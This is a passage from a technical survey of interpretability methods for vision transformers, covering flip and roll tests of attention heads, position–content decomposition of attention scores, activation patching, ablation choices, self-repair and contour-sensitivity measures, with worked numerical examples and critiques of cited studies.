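Flipping a photograph creates two such differences. It moves the contents while the position embeddings stay in place, and it mirrors the pixels inside each patch. *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) writes the transformation as a rearrangement of patches combined with a rotation or reflection within each one. A beak that pointed left now points right, which gives the patch a different token. A head that attends to left-pointing beaks would fail the realigned comparison even if it ignored position completely.

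Two partial flips can separate the effects of position and pixel content. One puts the patches in mirrored order without mirroring their pixels, so only the position embeddings can cause an error. The other mirrors each patch in place to test the effect of the pixels. Both break lines at the patch borders, so the images look unnatural. Rolling the image by a whole number of patches mirrors nothing and creates only one seam, but it can't test sensitivity to left-right direction.

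### Heads that attend by position

Walmer and colleagues found their fixed-direction heads without editing any images. They shifted each patch token's attention map so that the token sat in the centre, then averaged the maps over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. If a head attends to each token's left neighbour, its averaged map has a bright spot just left of centre. They call such heads "offset local". Other heads attended to the token itself, to its whole neighbourhood, or to a strip along its row or column.

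A very bright spot is good evidence of a fixed pattern, because an attention weight can't exceed one. If the left neighbour receives an average weight of 0.9, at most a fifth of the tokens can give it less than 0.5. A faint, broad spot is more ambiguous, since a head that attends to different things in different images could also produce it.

Walmer and colleagues believe that ViTs need offset heads because, unlike convolutional networks, they have no built-in way to check whether one feature lies directly to the left of another. A head that attends equally to all its neighbours can detect that a feature is nearby but not which side it is on. But finding offset heads in six models doesn't show that ViTs need them, and a version of DINOv2 without position embeddings, described below, segments photographs almost as well as the original.

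In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined how much each head's attention pattern varies between images. They ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through a ViT with 144 heads and kept the strongest 1% of the attention weights between patches, about two per patch. They then used a small neural network to compress each pattern into a short code. If a head's codes for all the images formed a tight, separate cluster, its pattern was largely "content-agnostic".

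In the second layer, four heads each attend to the neighbouring patch in a different direction (right, down, left or up), and four heads in the third layer do the same. In the third-layer heads, edge patches with no neighbour in that direction attend to the CLS token instead, so a flip test must treat edge patches separately. Content-dependent patterns, such as many patches attending to a cat's face, mostly appear in later layers.

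These results come from unedited photographs, which have their own regularities. For example, a head that attends more to bright neighbours would often attend upwards in outdoor scenes, because the sky is usually brighter than the ground. Turning the photographs upside down would show whether the head responds to brightness or to the upward direction.

### Splitting attention scores into position and content

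A head may use both position and content, so it is useful to measure how much each contributes. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, do this in two steps. They first split the token at position $p$ in image $x$ into three parts:

$$z_p(x) = \mu + \pi_p + c_p(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all images and positions, $\pi_p$ is the average at position $p$ minus $\mu$, and $c_p(x)$ is the remainder, which is treated as content.

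The second step splits the head's query-key matrix, $W = W_QW_K^\top$, into separate channels by singular value decomposition. Leaving out the usual scaling, the score between tokens $p$ and $q$ is

$$z_p W z_q^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(z_p\cdot u_i)(z_q\cdot v_i)$$

Each channel $i$, with strength $\sigma_i$, compares a direction $u_i$ in the querying token with a direction $v_i$ in the other token. Replacing each token with its three parts splits every channel into products such as position–position, content–position and content–content.

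If the querying token has position part 2 and content part 1, and the other token has position part 1 and content part 3, a channel of strength 1 gives a score of (2 + 1)(1 + 3) = 12, ignoring $\mu$. Of this, 2 comes from position–position, 3 from content–content, 6 from the querying token's position and the other token's content, and 1 from the querying token's content and the other token's position.

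Doshi and colleagues applied the method to a supervised ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with registers, using 5,000 ImageNet images. They measured each interaction's "energy", which is based on squared contributions and so gives extra weight to large ones. In the example, the mixed product of 6 is half of the score but 36/50 of the squared total. Content–content interactions had the most energy in both models, followed by content–position interactions. DINOv2 had more content–position energy than the supervised model in every layer. Individual heads tended to specialise in one of the three kinds of interaction, so some heads can be strongly positional even though content dominates across the whole network.

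As a check, they trained linear classifiers to identify a token's exact position. Accuracy was nearly perfect in early layers and about 20% in the deepest ones. When the classifiers used only the content part, accuracy fell to chance, about 0.5% for 196 positions. The drop to chance is almost mathematically guaranteed, because subtracting the average at each position gives every position the same mean. A nonlinear classifier would be a harder test.

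The labels "position" and "content" are also imprecise. Photographs often have sky at the top, so the average token there includes features of sky as well as position. Computing the averages over randomly rolled photographs would largely remove this problem. The content part also includes any interaction between content and position, such as when the model encodes faces differently on the left and on the right.

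Energy is also measured before the softmax, so it includes products that don't affect attention. Products involving the other token's $\mu$ can have a lot of energy, but they raise all the scores in a row equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Flip and roll tests measure the attention pattern itself. A position–position head's pattern should match the original at the same grid positions, and a content–content head's pattern should match it after realignment, apart from the effect of mirrored pixels.

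### Transformed photographs in DINOv2

In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured how much position information a model's final patch features contain and how much a later classifier relies on it. They first used linear regression to predict each patch's coordinates from its features in 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same everywhere. The $R^2$ was 0.86 for a small DINOv2 model, 0.97 for DINOv3 and 0.79 for MAE, but only 0.12 for CLIP and 0.07 for a supervised ViT. DINOv3 had the highest score even though it encodes only relative position.

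In DINOv2, this score stayed fairly constant across layers, whereas Doshi and colleagues found that a patch's exact position became much harder to identify in later layers. The two results are compatible if later layers keep a patch's approximate location but not its exact grid cell.

For the second test, Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a linear classifier to segment ordinary photographs, using the features of an unmodified DINOv2. They then transformed each test photograph, extracted the features, undid the movement and applied the classifier. They repeated this with two fine-tuned versions of DINOv2. One had no position embeddings. The other used ALiBi, which replaces position embeddings with a penalty on attention between distant patches. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions:

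| Model | Original | Roll | Upside-down flip | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.476 | 0.456 |
| No position embeddings | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.482 | 0.436 |
| ALiBi | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.499 | 0.445 |

DINOv2's features contain a lot of position information, but the roll hardly affects its segmentation score, so the classifier evidently makes little use of that information.

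The model without position embeddings treats the image as an unordered collection of patches, so rearranging them can't lower its score. Its drop from 0.757 to 0.482 after a flip must therefore come from flipping the pixels inside the patches. DINOv2's score falls by a similar amount, probably mostly for the same reason. A left-right flip may do much less damage, since mirrored scenes look far more ordinary than upside-down ones. In Nugrahaningsih's comparison, a left-right flip barely changed DINOv2's final image embedding.

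These scores can't identify the heads responsible. As with whole-image embeddings, a score can stay stable while individual heads change a lot, especially since the segmentation classifier uses only some of the information in the features. A drop could also start in the first tokens and carry through heads that work just as before. But comparing the three models shows that the drop can occur without position embeddings, so the response to turned patches is a good place to start looking.

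### Heads that trade places

A layer can be equivariant even when its individual heads are not. For example, one head might attend to the left neighbour and another to the right. After a left-right flip and realignment, each head has the attention pattern the other had before. Neither head is equivariant on its own, but if their outputs also swap, the layer's total output is equivariant.

Ông and Bökman proved that if an attention layer is exactly equivariant to a group of transformations, each transformation maps every head either to itself or to another head. Heads with identical query-key matrices count as one, and heads that contribute nothing are excluded. They also trained a vision transformer on pictures of arrows to output the arrows' directions and how those directions changed across the image. Its last attention layer had six heads and no built-in symmetry. After training, quarter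 turns and reflections permuted heads 0, 1, 2 and 4, and mapped heads 3 and 5 each to themselves.

The earlier layers of that model were equivariant by design, so an ordinary ViT may be less orderly. The theorem also covers only exact equivariance in a single layer. Even so, it is sensible to compare each head's realigned pattern with those of all the heads in its layer:

$$E_{h,h'} = \lVert A_{h'}(T(x)) - \Pi_T A_h(x)\Pi_T^\top\rVert$$

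The four neighbour heads that Li and colleagues found in one layer are obvious candidates for these tests. Rotating the image by a quarter turn should match each head with the next, and flipping it left to right should swap the left and right heads while leaving the other two matched with themselves.

### Flipping tokens inside the network

One can also flip the tokens partway through the network instead of the image. *When Geometry Aligns* does this with the patch tokens at block 5 of a ViT-B/16, using only reflections. Head 0 still attends to the same parts of the object, now at their mirrored locations.

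This outcome follows from the architecture. A standard ViT adds position embeddings only at the input, so by block 5 each token carries its position information with it. By the proof above, rearranging the patch tokens from that point on only rearranges everything that follows. The experiment is a good check on the realignment code, since the error should be zero up to rounding, but it can't show whether a head relies on position or content.

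The choice of head also limits the conclusions. The researchers picked head 0 after looking at its attention maps, because it focused compactly and consistently on foreground objects. A head chosen for this reason is likely to appear to follow objects, and the other 143 heads may behave differently. Measuring all 144 would avoid the problem. If that is impractical, researchers can choose heads on one set of images and test them on another, though the result still applies only to the chosen heads.

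The comparison of simple patterns with their mirror images, described earlier, also uses head 0. On a 4 by 4 grid, the average cosine similarity was 0.570 for horizontal stripes, 0.581 for vertical stripes and 1.000 for a round blob. The researchers conclude that the head responds more consistently to patterns with no preferred direction. But a left-right flip leaves horizontal stripes unchanged, so they should have scored exactly 1, as should the vertical stripes if the code flipped the patterns upside down instead. The images or the calculation probably contain an error, so these numbers are weak evidence about the head.

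### Fitting the transformation

The CLS token has no grid position, so it cannot be realigned. One can instead fit an operator $M$ that predicts the features of the transformed image from those of the original, $f(T(x)) \approx Mf(x)$. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) fitted such linear operators to DINOv2 features. The $R^2$ was 0.71 to 0.80 for translations and 0.43 to 0.45 for rotations within the image plane. When the operators had to preserve lengths and angles, the scores fell to between −0.06 and 0.51 for translations and between 0.17 and 0.31 for rotations. DINOv2's features therefore change fairly predictably under translation and less so under rotation, but operators that preserve lengths and angles miss much of the change.

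For some heads, no operator can predict the output after a transformation from the output before it. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) shows that such an operator exists only if any two inputs with the same features still have the same features after the transformation. Suppose a head records only the brightness of the left half of an image. Two photographs with equally bright left halves but right halves of different brightness give the same output. After a left-right flip their outputs differ, so no function of the original output can predict both. A poor fit may therefore mean that the head has discarded the necessary information, even if the information it kept is perfectly readable.

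A good score can also mislead. Sun mainly studied hue, and found that operators based on the measured structure predicted the features of recoloured images with an error of 0.17% to 0.40%, less than a tenth of the error from assuming that the features don't change. But on one geometric measure, a random rotation of the feature space sometimes scored higher than a correctly fitted operator, even though the rotation destroyed the network's later behaviour.

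The operator fitted for a flip should therefore predict the features of held-out flipped images better than assuming that the features don't change. Applying it twice should restore the original features, since flipping an image twice restores the image. The most direct test is to insert the predicted features into the network and check whether the later layers respond as they do to a real flipped photograph.

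## Testing whether a head causes the effect

A head's output can shift even if the head detects nothing itself. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all patches just averages their values. If we remove the colour from a photograph, the earlier layers produce different tokens, so the average changes too. After measuring a shift, we therefore still need to find out where it originates and whether later layers use it. To answer either question, we have to change activations inside the network as well as pixels.

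### Attention, values and inheritance

For one token, a head's output before projection is $o = \sum_j A_j v_j$, where $A_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is that token's value vector. If an edit changes the weights by $\Delta A_j$ and the values by $\Delta v_j$, the new output is $\sum_j (A_j + \Delta A_j)(v_j + \Delta v_j)$. Multiplying this out and subtracting the original output leaves three terms:

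$$\Delta o = \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_j\,v_j}_{\text{attention term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j A_j\,\Delta v_j}_{\text{value term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_j\,\Delta v_j}_{\text{product term}}$$

Take a head that attends to two patches, with single numbers as values:

| Change | Weights | Values | Output | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 4) | 3 | 0 |
| Values halve | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 2) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
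| Weights move | (0.9, 0.1) | (2, 4) | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| Both | (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 2) | 1.1 | −1.9 |

The separate shifts add up to −2.3, but the combined shift is −1.9 because the product term adds +0.4. Using the average values in the attention term and the average weights in the value term divides the product term equally between the two causes, giving −0.6 for attention and −1.3 for values.

A head's value term can easily come from changes made earlier in the network, because almost any change in the incoming tokens changes the head's values. A random projection from 768 dimensions to 64 keeps, on average, a twelfth of a change's squared length, so even the output of a head unrelated to colour will usually shift a little when colour is removed. Layer normalisation can add to this shift, because a large change in one component of a token also rescales the components the head uses.

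A large attention term shows that the head draws on different patches after the edit, but not that the head itself detects the edit, because queries and keys, like values, are computed from the incoming tokens. Suppose an earlier head detects colour and adds a marker to the token of a red patch, and this marker raises the patch's score in a later head by 2.2. If there are two patches and their scores were previously equal, the softmax weights change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1). The later head's attention pattern now depends on colour because the earlier head detected it.

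Restoring all of a head's inputs always removes its shift, since the head's weights are fixed. A more informative test restores one upstream component at a time during the perturbed run and measures how much of the head's shift remains. If restoring a single head in layer 3 removes 80% of the shift in a layer 9 head, most of the colour detection probably happens in layer 3 or before. Heads in the first layer are the simplest case, because their inputs come straight from the pixels and position embeddings.

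### Patching between the original and perturbed runs

Activation patching applies the same idea to the network's prediction. We run the network on the original image $x$ and the perturbed image $T(x)$ and store every head's output. Then we run $T(x)$ again, replace one head's output with the stored one from $x$, and let the later layers continue from there. If $y$ measures the prediction, the recovery score is

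$$R_h = \frac{y(T(x);\,h \leftarrow x) - y(T(x))}{y(x) - y(T(x))}$$

where $h \leftarrow x$ means that head $h$'s output comes from the run on $x$. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original prediction. Patching in the opposite direction, from the perturbed run into the original one, gives a damage score:

$$B_h = \frac{y(x) - y(x;\,h \leftarrow T(x))}{y(x) - y(T(x))}$$

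Suppose a classifier's score for "lemon" minus its score for "lime" is 4 on a colour photograph and −1 on the greyscale version. Copying one head's output from the colour run into the grey run raises the difference from −1 to 1, so the recovery is (1 − (−1))/5 = 0.4. Copying the head's grey output into the colour run lowers the difference from 4 to 3.5, so the damage is 0.5/5 = 0.1. Recovery and damage both become unstable if the edit barely changes the prediction, because the denominator is then close to zero.

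One can also patch only the attention pattern or only the values to see which of the two affects the prediction. Another test is to copy in the head's output from a control perturbation, such as a low-contrast colour image. If this harms the prediction as much as copying in the output from the greyscale image, the effect probably has little to do with colour.

For $y$, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses a threshold, so it can miss heads that each contribute a little. Probability responds unevenly to changes in the logits, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. The logit difference also increases when a patch only lowers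 the wrong answer's logit, so it is worth checking both logits separately.

### Sufficient, necessary, direct and total

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching a head's original output into the perturbed run tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Corrupting the head's output in the original run tests whether the original output is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

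Suppose a network recognises a lemon only if head A detects yellow and head B detects an oval shape, and an edit replaces the lemon with a red brick. Restoring head A alone in the brick run does not bring back recognition, because head B still detects no oval. Corrupting either head in the lemon run breaks recognition, so corruption identifies both heads. If yellow or an oval shape were enough on its own, restoring either head would bring back recognition, but corrupting only one would not break it.

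A late head can also show high recovery when it inherits the effect from earlier layers, because its output in the original run already reflects what those layers computed about the image. If a head in layer 3 detects yellow and one in layer 11 passes this on to the CLS token, restoring the layer 11 head's original output may bring back the prediction "lemon" even though the layer 3 head still has its output from the greyscale run.

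Patching as described so far measures a head's total effect, because all later layers recompute their outputs. To measure the direct effect, we hold the later heads and MLPs at their outputs from before the patch, so the change reaches only the final readout. The layer 3 head could have a direct effect near zero and a large total effect. Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition of CLIP's embedding covers only the direct effect.

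Path patching extends this to any pair of components by letting a change in one reach only the other. It can show whether a head affects the prediction through a second head, or affects it directly while the second head amplifies or dampens the result. Ordinary patching can give the same scores in both cases.

The copied activation may also not match the other activations in the run that receives it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, tests on held-out examples and control patches of unrelated activations. If copying in activations from ten randomly chosen heads in the same layer restores the prediction just as often, the original result is little evidence that the chosen head in particular causes the effect.

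### Patching within an image encoder

In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) applied patching to vision transformers, but to image patches instead of heads. They copied the activations of one patch and its immediate neighbours from a run on a photograph into a run on a blank image, then measured the score of the target class. Repeating this for every patch produced a map of the regions that support the prediction.

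They copied activations only in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In the early layers, patches mostly gather information from other parts of the same object, but in later layers they also take in more and more of the background. A late activation at the position of a dog's ear may therefore describe much more than the ear, and this also makes patches of late head outputs hard to interpret.

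To check the maps, Izadi and colleagues measured the class score while revealing the highest-ranked pixels first, and again while deleting them first. The gap between the two scores was 30.8 points for a ViT-L/16, compared with 22.8 for the best of nine other methods. Their method also had the largest gap for CLIP and DINOv2, but not for DeiT3, another supervised ViT. Intermediate activations thus seem fairly good at locating the evidence a ViT uses, but the experiment doesn't show which heads produced those activations.

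### NOTICE: pairs of meaningful images

Much of the work on patching individual heads concerns models that answer questions about images. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues studied two of these models, BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2025). Earlier work on BLIP had corrupted images with Gaussian noise, which produces unnatural inputs. Golovanevsky and colleagues instead paired photographs that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass.

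They built two-choice questions from three datasets, covering subjects, actions and objects (SVO-Probes), the states of objects (MIT-States) and facial expressions. For example, a question might ask whether a person is happy or angry. They then copied activations from the run on the matching image into the run on the other image. In a separate test, they left the image unchanged and replaced the answer options.

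The type of corruption affected the results. With image pairs, patching the MLPs had its main effect in the middle layers, whereas with noise it had a noticeable effect only in the last layers. Pairs made by redrawing part of an image with Stable Diffusion gave a pattern similar to the photographs. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the middle-layer result more credible partly because it agrees with work on language models, but this agreement is suggestive rather than independent proof. The photographs in each pair aren't edited copies of each other, so the background and pose can change along with the animal.

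They called a head "universal" if its effect on the logit difference was consistently at least two standard deviations above the average. By chance, about 2% of heads would pass this threshold in one test if the effects followed a bell curve, but few would keep passing it across tasks. In BLIP, three heads qualified:

| Head in BLIP | Important when they changed | Apparent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
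| Layer 0, head 11 | The text | Reduces attention to outlier patches |
| Layer 3, head 0 | The image or the text | Attends to the object named in the text |
| Layer 5, head 3 | The image | Attends away from that object |

On faces, the layer 3 head attended to the mouth, while the layer 5 head reduced attention to outliers instead of avoiding an object. In LLaVA, seven heads were important for both images and text, and all seven mainly spread attention away from outlier patches. The patching results support the claim that these heads matter, but the descriptions of their behaviour are less certain because they come from looking at attention maps.

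All of these heads come after the image encoder, so the experiment shows how the models use visual information that has already been encoded. BLIP's are cross-attention heads in its image-grounded text encoder, where text tokens attend to the image features. LLaVA's are self-attention heads in its language model, which receives image features and text in one sequence. The same method would work on heads inside the image encoder, but these findings don't apply to those heads.

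### V-SEAM: edited concepts

*V-SEAM* pairs each photograph with an edited copy, so the two images are more alike. It studies LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, each with 7 billion parameters, on 12,647 yes-or-no questions about attributes, objects and relations. For each question, GPT-4o proposed an edit, such as changing red to green. One program outlined the region to change and another redrew it. The researchers checked the edits by hand and discarded about 10% of them. They kept only cases in which the model answered correctly for the original image and its answer changed after the edit. This ensures that there is an effect to recover, but it excludes edits that left the answer unchanged.

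Patching whole layers suggested that LLaVA and InstructBLIP connect text with objects earlier than with attributes or relations. At the last token of the question, attention had its largest effect in layer 16 of LLaVA and layer 13 of InstructBLIP, before the most influential MLPs in layers 18 and 23.

To find important heads, the researchers switched to a different test. They masked one head at a time and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. "Positive" heads were those whose masking most reduced it on questions the model had answered correctly, and "negative" heads were those whose masking most increased it on questions the model had got wrong. They then removed ten heads of each kind:

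| Heads removed | LLaVA accuracy | InstructBLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Ten positive | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Ten negative | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Ten random | 84.6% | 87.3% |

The random removals serve as a control, making it unlikely that removing just any ten heads would produce these changes. Strengthening the positive heads and weakening the negative ones raised accuracy further, to 89.5% for LLaVA and 91.7% for InstructBLIP. The researchers mostly selected and tested heads on the same questions, which exaggerates such gains. But adjusting the selected heads also slightly improved LLaVA on a separate benchmark, so the effect isn't only overfitting.

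The head test can identify heads that matter for questions about colour, but not heads whose response to a colour edit changes the answer, because it doesn't compare an image with its edited copy. As in the study of image pairs, the heads are in the language model, not the image encoder.

Both studies tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the important heads they list do not overlap. Golovanevsky and colleagues copied activations between images and measured logits, whereas *V-SEAM* masked heads and measured probabilities, and the two studies used different questions. The heads identified as important therefore seem to depend heavily on the test.

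The masking method may have contributed. *V-SEAM* replaces a head's output before projection with the average output of the other heads in its layer. As explained earlier, the coordinates of these outputs are partly arbitrary and needn't correspond across heads. The average is therefore not a neutral value, and the output projection may turn it into a vector that the head would never normally produce.

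### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The usual forms of ablation replace a head's output with zero, its average over many images, or its output on another, randomly chosen image (resample ablation). Suppose a head's output along some direction averages 10 and varies between 9 and 11. Zero ablation moves it by about 10, although only the variation of ±1 distinguishes one image from another. Later layers then receive an input unlike any they received in training, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive for this reason, and had to keep more components with it to maintain good performance.

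Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output and removes the variation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each token position, which also makes sense for photographs, where the top row often shows sky. The mean may still be a vector that no image produces. For example, if a head outputs −5 for cats and 5 for dogs, the mean is 0, which the head outputs for neither animal.

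Resample ablation always inserts a real output, but that output carries misleading information about another image. It also changes the output more than mean ablation does. If outputs vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, replacing one with the mean moves it by about $\sigma$, while replacing it with another independent output moves it by about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compared the two methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In MambaVision-T, which combines attention with another kind of layer, resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of 12 blocks and significantly less in none.

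Patching in a head's output from the perturbed image is a narrower kind of ablation. It removes only what the edit changed, whereas mean ablation removes everything the head conveys about the image. A head may be essential for recognising dogs even if replacing its output with the one from a greyscale copy has no effect.

Kousar and Zia also tested whether the damage depends on what the ablation removes or only on its size and location. They calculated the change that mean ablation makes to a block's output, shuffled its channels and added the result instead. The shuffled change has the same length at every token but no longer matches what the block computed. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary ViT, the real ablation did significantly more damage in five of 12 attention layers, and the shuffled change did significantly more in two. In the first layer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage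 points and the shuffled change lowered it by 10.1.

In MambaVision-T, the real and shuffled changes did almost the same damage on average, so a drop in accuracy mostly reflects how fragile the network is at that point. These experiments removed whole blocks, but the same control would work for single heads, by shuffling the change in the head's projected output and checking whether the real change does more damage.

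### Redundancy and compensation

Removing a head that matters may also do no damage if other heads supply the same information. Kousar and Zia found strong signs of redundancy between blocks. Removing MambaVision-T's six attention blocks one at a time reduced performance by a total of about 3 percentage points, but removing all six together reduced it by 20.6. Shuffled changes of the same size, aligned with one another in the same way, reduced it by 7.8. Most of the extra damage therefore came from losing what the blocks jointly compute.

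The detailed evidence for single heads comes from language models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced individual heads' outputs with outputs from other text and found that later components often made up for part of the loss. This self-repair was widespread but imperfect and noisy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that it restores about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 to the correct word's logit would have a direct effect of −2 but a total effect of only −0.6, because later components would add back 1.4.

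Several mechanisms can compensate for a removed head. In GPT-2 small, three heads copy the correct name to the end of sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". When researchers remove these heads, some backup heads take over part of the task. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to two other heads, which normally lower the copied name's score. They lower it by less when the copying heads are removed, because there is less of a signal to suppress.

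*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some components already counteract a head in the intact model, and that this explains much of what looks like repair after the head is removed. Removing the head completely gives only one data point, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change. Scaling the head's output to 75%, 50% and 25% before removing it would help tell them apart.

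Removing heads one at a time can easily miss backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. A randomly chosen head from the eight known backups ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, little better than chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew once the three main heads were removed raised this to 94%. In a ViT, it would likewise make sense to ablate suspected colour heads in groups, and to retest each remaining head after removing the strongest ones.

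### A head's role depends on the other heads

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) studied all heads together in four Llama 3 language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1 and trained the gates to improve the model's predictions on a task, leaving the model unchanged. They did this once with slight pressure to open the gates and once with slight pressure to close them. A gate that stays open in both cases marks a facilitating head, and one that stays closed in both marks an interfering head. If the gate follows the pressure, the head is irrelevant to the task.

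Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds for each model and task. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but far fewer were in every run. On syntax questions, at most 1.5% of a model's heads were always facilitating, compared with 18% to 38% on mathematics. The models apparently contain several overlapping sets of heads that can each perform the task, so a head may be essential in one set and irrelevant in another. They point out that the method shows which heads matter but not what those heads compute.

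The same may be true of vision transformers, but these numbers don't establish it. *V-SEAM* offers a hint from the language part of LLaVA, where head 11 in layer 0 is among the positive heads for questions about objects and the negative heads for questions about relations.

### Causal importance and usefulness

A head can have a large causal effect and still hurt the model's performance. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, using the image encoder of a Chinese version of CLIP, a ViT-B with 144 heads. They suppressed one head at a time and measured how well the model found the right image for a caption. Their measure, mean recall, averages how often the right image ranked first, in the top five and in the top ten.

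The intact model scored 79.9%. Suppressing head 6 in the last layer raised the score to 81.1%, while suppressing head 1 in the same layer lowered it to 76.2%. Suppressing most heads changed the score by no more than half a percentage point. Heads 1 and 6 both clearly affect the result, but of the two, only head 1 helps with this task.

The largest gain among 144 heads is probably due in part to luck. To check the overall pattern, Lin and colleagues suppressed all the heads that had seemed harmful on the first set of images and measured mean recall on a separate test set. Mean recall rose from 81.1% to 82.6%, so at least some of these heads hinder retrieval.

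The paper's method weakens a head without removing it. It multiplies the attention weights on all image patches by 0.1 and then rescales each row to sum to one, which increases the weight on the CLS token. If the CLS token starts with a weight of 0.5, it ends up with 0.5/0.55 ≈ 0.91, and the patches have little influence left. If it starts with 0.1, it ends up with 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.53, and the head still takes almost half its input from the patches. The strength of the intervention therefore varies from head to head, and a small effect may mean that the head kept much of its input from the patches.

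Whether a head is harmful also depends on the images. Lin and colleagues used a search algorithm and 1,000 ordinary captioned photographs to choose a set of heads to suppress in the English CLIP. They then measured how often the model ranked the right image first for a caption on a different benchmark. Suppressing the heads raised this rate from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural images but lowered it from 27.7% to 20.3% for pictures of program code.

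## Synthetic-image experiments on colour, shape and contour

Experimenters set every property of a synthetic image in the program that draws it, so they can change one property at a time more easily than in a photograph. Tartaglini and Lepori relied on this in the contour experiment outlined earlier.

### Sliding a patch of a blob's outline

Tartaglini and Lepori slid a patch of the blob's outline in small steps from misaligned on one side, through alignment with the rest of the outline ($t = 0$), to misaligned on the other. At each step they recorded the largest attention weight from any neighbouring outline patch to the moving patch, and they averaged the results over every patch on the outline.

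The continuity sensitivity index of head $h$ is the ratio of this average to the one for the control patch, turned by 90 degrees, with a floor of 1:

$$S_h(t) = \max\!\left(1,\ \frac{a_h(t)}{a_h^{\mathrm{rot}}(t)}\right)$$

where $a_h(t)$ is the average weight for the unrotated patch and $a_h^{\mathrm{rot}}(t)$ the average for the rotated one. If the neighbours give the aligned patch a weight of 0.24 and the rotated patch 0.03, the index is 8. It would also be 8 for weights of 0.008 and 0.001, which would hardly affect the head's output, so the weights themselves are worth reporting too.

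Plotting the index against $t$ gives a tuning curve, which neuroscientists use to describe what a neuron responds to. In the highest-scoring heads, such as head 10 in layer 1 of CLIP ViT-B/16, the curve peaks at the value of $t$ where the outline joins up, and it falls off on both sides of that value.

### What the rotation control leaves open

The control rules out pixel content and position as explanations for a high index, but rotation also changes how much the patch resembles its neighbours. Adjacent patches on a smooth outline have edges running in nearly the same direction, and a quarter turn puts the rotated patch's edge at nearly right angles to theirs. A head that attends to patches with similar edges could therefore score highly without detecting whether the lines meet. The tuning curve only partly rules this out, because sliding a patch changes its pixels and can also make it less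 like its neighbours.

In two untrained networks, heads scored 1 in every layer except the first, where some scored higher. Tartaglini and Lepori think the higher scores reflect pixel-level information in the first layer. The untrained networks had learned nothing about contours, so simple pixel comparisons can evidently raise the index.

One could test for similarity directly by placing two copies of a patch that contains a horizontal edge either side by side, so that the edges form a continuous line, or one above the other, so that they form two parallel lines. A head that responds only to similarity should attend equally strongly between the copies in both arrangements, while a continuity head should attend more strongly when they are side by side. A head that always attends sideways would show the same pattern as the continuity head, so the test also needs vertical edges, for which a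 continuity head should attend more strongly when one copy is above the other.

Rotating the patch by 180 degrees would be another useful control. If a straight edge runs through the middle of the patch, the rotation keeps it aligned with the edge in neighbouring patches but swaps the blob's colour with the background's. A head that follows the edge should still respond, whereas a head that matches coloured surfaces should not.

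The floor of 1 discards information as well. A head that gives the rotated patch twice as much attention has a ratio of 0.5, but its index is 1, the same as for a head with no preference. The index therefore can't identify heads that respond to breaks in a contour. Random variation can also raise a score above 1 but never lower it below 1. The natural logarithm of the ratio, without a floor, would avoid both problems, since an 8-to-1 preference gives 2.08 in one direction and −2.08 in the other.

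### Seven models and three kinds of image

Tartaglini and Lepori measured all 144 heads in each of seven models: DINO, DINOv2, MAE, two versions of CLIP and two supervised ViTs. Every model had heads with a high index, mostly in the first four layers.

They then repeated the test on open curves, drawn as lines six pixels thick, and on objects in ImageNet photographs. For the photographs they measured only the aligned position, because sliding a patch would create unnatural breaks in the background. They also tried both quarter turns for the control and used whichever attracted more attention, which makes the test stricter.

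The heads' scores on blobs, curves and photographs had an average correlation of 0.664 across models and pairs of datasets. The reported significance levels imply that the individual correlations ranged from about 0.29 to 0.86. If most heads score close to 1, a few high-scoring heads largely determine these correlations. Rank correlations, which give extreme scores no extra weight, were as low as about 0.21.

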